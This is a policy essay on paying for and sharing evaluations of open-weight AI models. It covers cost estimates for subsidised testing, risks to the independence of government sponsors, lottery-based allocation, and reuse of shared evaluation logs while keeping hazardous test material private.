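
The argument for public funding is that many organizations benefit from evaluations but few will pay for them. If an evaluator shows that a popular open-weight model can carry out a long cyberattack, for example, software companies, hospitals and governments all learn something useful. Evaluators who depend on sales will tend to run tests that one client wants and can keep private. Markets usually produce too little of goods with such widely shared benefits, and governments commonly pay for them instead.

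Developers create the risk, so it is hard to dispute that they should, in fairness, pay for the testing. However, many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and American and European governments have limited means of charging them. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, suggests making compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling in the American market. A testing fee could be one such condition. Passing such a law would take years, though, and the models have already been released. Taxpayers could fund the first tests until a levy is ready to replace the subsidy.

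The sums are also small. A fairly thorough test of one very large model costs about $74,000 to $86,000. That covers two weeks on a B300 node ($29,218), twenty adapter experiments on Tinker ($8,900), and three staff for three to four months at the modest salary used earlier ($36,000 to $48,000). RAND's review found 37 families of open-weight models in 16 months, and testing one model from each at this price would cost about $3 million. That estimate leaves out expert graders and private test material, which could multiply the total, but most of those 37 models need much less hardware than Kimi K3. Britain's cloud pilot alone could provide up to £8 million.

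The next step in the argument, that a shortage of compute prevents these tests, is weaker. In the estimate above, staff account for about half the cost. Chatham House's comment *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that what matters is the capacity to evaluate advanced systems, and that the UK's advantage is the technical credibility of its AI Security Institute. If a government gave 10,000 GPU-hours to a group that had never run a multi-node model, the group might use them up on failed runs.

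This objection is stronger against providing GPUs alone than against subsidies in general. Britain's cloud pilot offers projects help from research software engineers, and an evaluation scheme could do the same. Skilled staff are not always enough, though. CAISI has good engineers, but the institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. Compute is the obstacle for an experienced team without hardware, while a team that lacks both experience and hardware would benefit more from a working endpoint than from a raw compute allocation.

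A subsidy should go mainly to private tests, tests that modify a model, and long agent tests. Short tests of bias or refusals already cost only a few dollars and don't need public money. For large new models, falling token prices are much less likely to make the subsidy unnecessary in a year or two, because an evaluator can't switch to a cheaper model and GPU rental has become more expensive. Cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of modifying a model unless a service offers fine-tuning for it.

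The case also assumes that a government would be a more independent sponsor than a company, but governments have interests too. The American Secretary of Commerce used CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek to argue against relying on foreign AI, and an official who wanted more results like that could favour teams likely to produce them. UKRI scores Gateway applications partly on how well they support government priorities, so a team that planned to test a model from a British company backed by ministers might worry that its application would score lower.

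Lotteries reduce this risk cheaply. UKRI already uses one to choose among Gateway applications of similar quality, and the cloud pilot planned a ballot if too many people applied. An evaluation scheme could check only whether a team is competent and its test is safe, then choose at random among those that pass. It could also publish every refusal and the reason for it. Charities and foreign governments would still need to fund some evaluators, because a lottery would not stop a government from closing the whole scheme.

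These replies justify a modest, targeted subsidy better than a large general one. Their weakest point is the lack of evidence about results. A scheme may pay for tests that would have happened anyway, or for reports that nobody uses. Britain's cloud pilot asks both successful and unsuccessful applicants to take part in an assessment of the scheme. Comparing the two groups would show what difference the cloud credit made, especially if a lottery had decided who received it. A pilot for evaluators could copy that design and record how many tests each group finished, how soon after a model's release they finished them, and whether any developer or host changed something as a result.

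### Paying once for the same result

Evaluators could also save money by sharing results they have already paid for. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer running an expensive benchmark, a university repeating part of it, an auditor paying for it again, and a journalist paying a fourth time to check the leaderboard. If all four ran all of PaperBench on the same model at $9,500 each, they would spend $38,000, including $28,500 on results that already existed.

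A published score usually leaves out the scaffold, the prompt and the separate attempts, so nobody can tell whether the score can be used in another study. Logs are more useful. For example, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard used its logs to find that faults in the test environment had affected roughly 40% of runs on two of its benchmarks. A group with only the final scores would have attributed the effects of those faults to the agents.

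Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, gives such records a common format. It specifies how to describe a result and provides a program that checks whether a file follows the format. Converters translate logs from HELM, Inspect and the LM Evaluation Harness, so evaluators can keep using their existing software. Dozens of contributors have added results to a public collection on Hugging Face.

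The saving depends on how many of the runs a study needs are already there:

*cost with sharing = cost of all runs × (1 − share of runs available in usable form)*

A team comparing a new model with five older ones on an agent benchmark that costs $800 per model would pay $4,800 to run all six. If the collection has usable results for the five older models, the team would pay only $800. Ndzomga's method for shortening benchmarks requires results from earlier agents, which shared logs could also supply.

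The coalition, which is promoting its own format, says that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shortening benchmarks combined, but it gives no calculation. Using a result twice halves its cost per use, which only matches the lower end of the two- to 3.5-fold saving from choosing agent tasks carefully. The claim is more plausible for benchmarks that involve training a model, because no general method exists for shortening them. Evaluators can also combine sharing with shortening.

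Machine-learning researchers have done this successfully before. NAS-Bench-101 used more than 100 years of processor time on Google's TPUs to train a large set of small neural networks and record the results. Other researchers could then look up a result that would have taken them between one and more than 100 GPU-hours to produce. Those records stayed useful because the set of networks was fixed. Open-weight language models keep changing, and the collection contains nothing about a new model on the day it comes out. In the example above, the team would still need to spend the remaining $800 to find out whether the new model is dangerous.

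Keeping test questions private also limits what evaluators can share. A full log of a hacking test contains the task, the model's attempts and often the solution. If the log is published, developers may train models on it, and a log of a successful attack could help a criminal. An evaluator can still publish the score, number of attempts, token use and settings, and let a trusted second group inspect the rest. Readers can then compare models tested by the same evaluator, but outsiders can't reuse the individual answers.

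Depositors can also make mistakes or leave out bad results. The format checker can confirm that a file is complete, but not that the host applied every setting or that a developer reported all of its runs. A team that relies on someone else's results should first rerun a random sample of the tasks. Rerunning a tenth of the five older evaluations in the example would cost $400 and still leave a saving of $3,600.

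Public funders could make sharing much more common by requiring it. NAIRR and Isambard-AI already require researchers to publish their results, but don't specify a format for evaluation logs. A scheme could pay for one careful evaluation run of each major new model and publish the logs within days, withholding private and hazardous material. Small teams could then spend their own money on questions the first run didn't cover.
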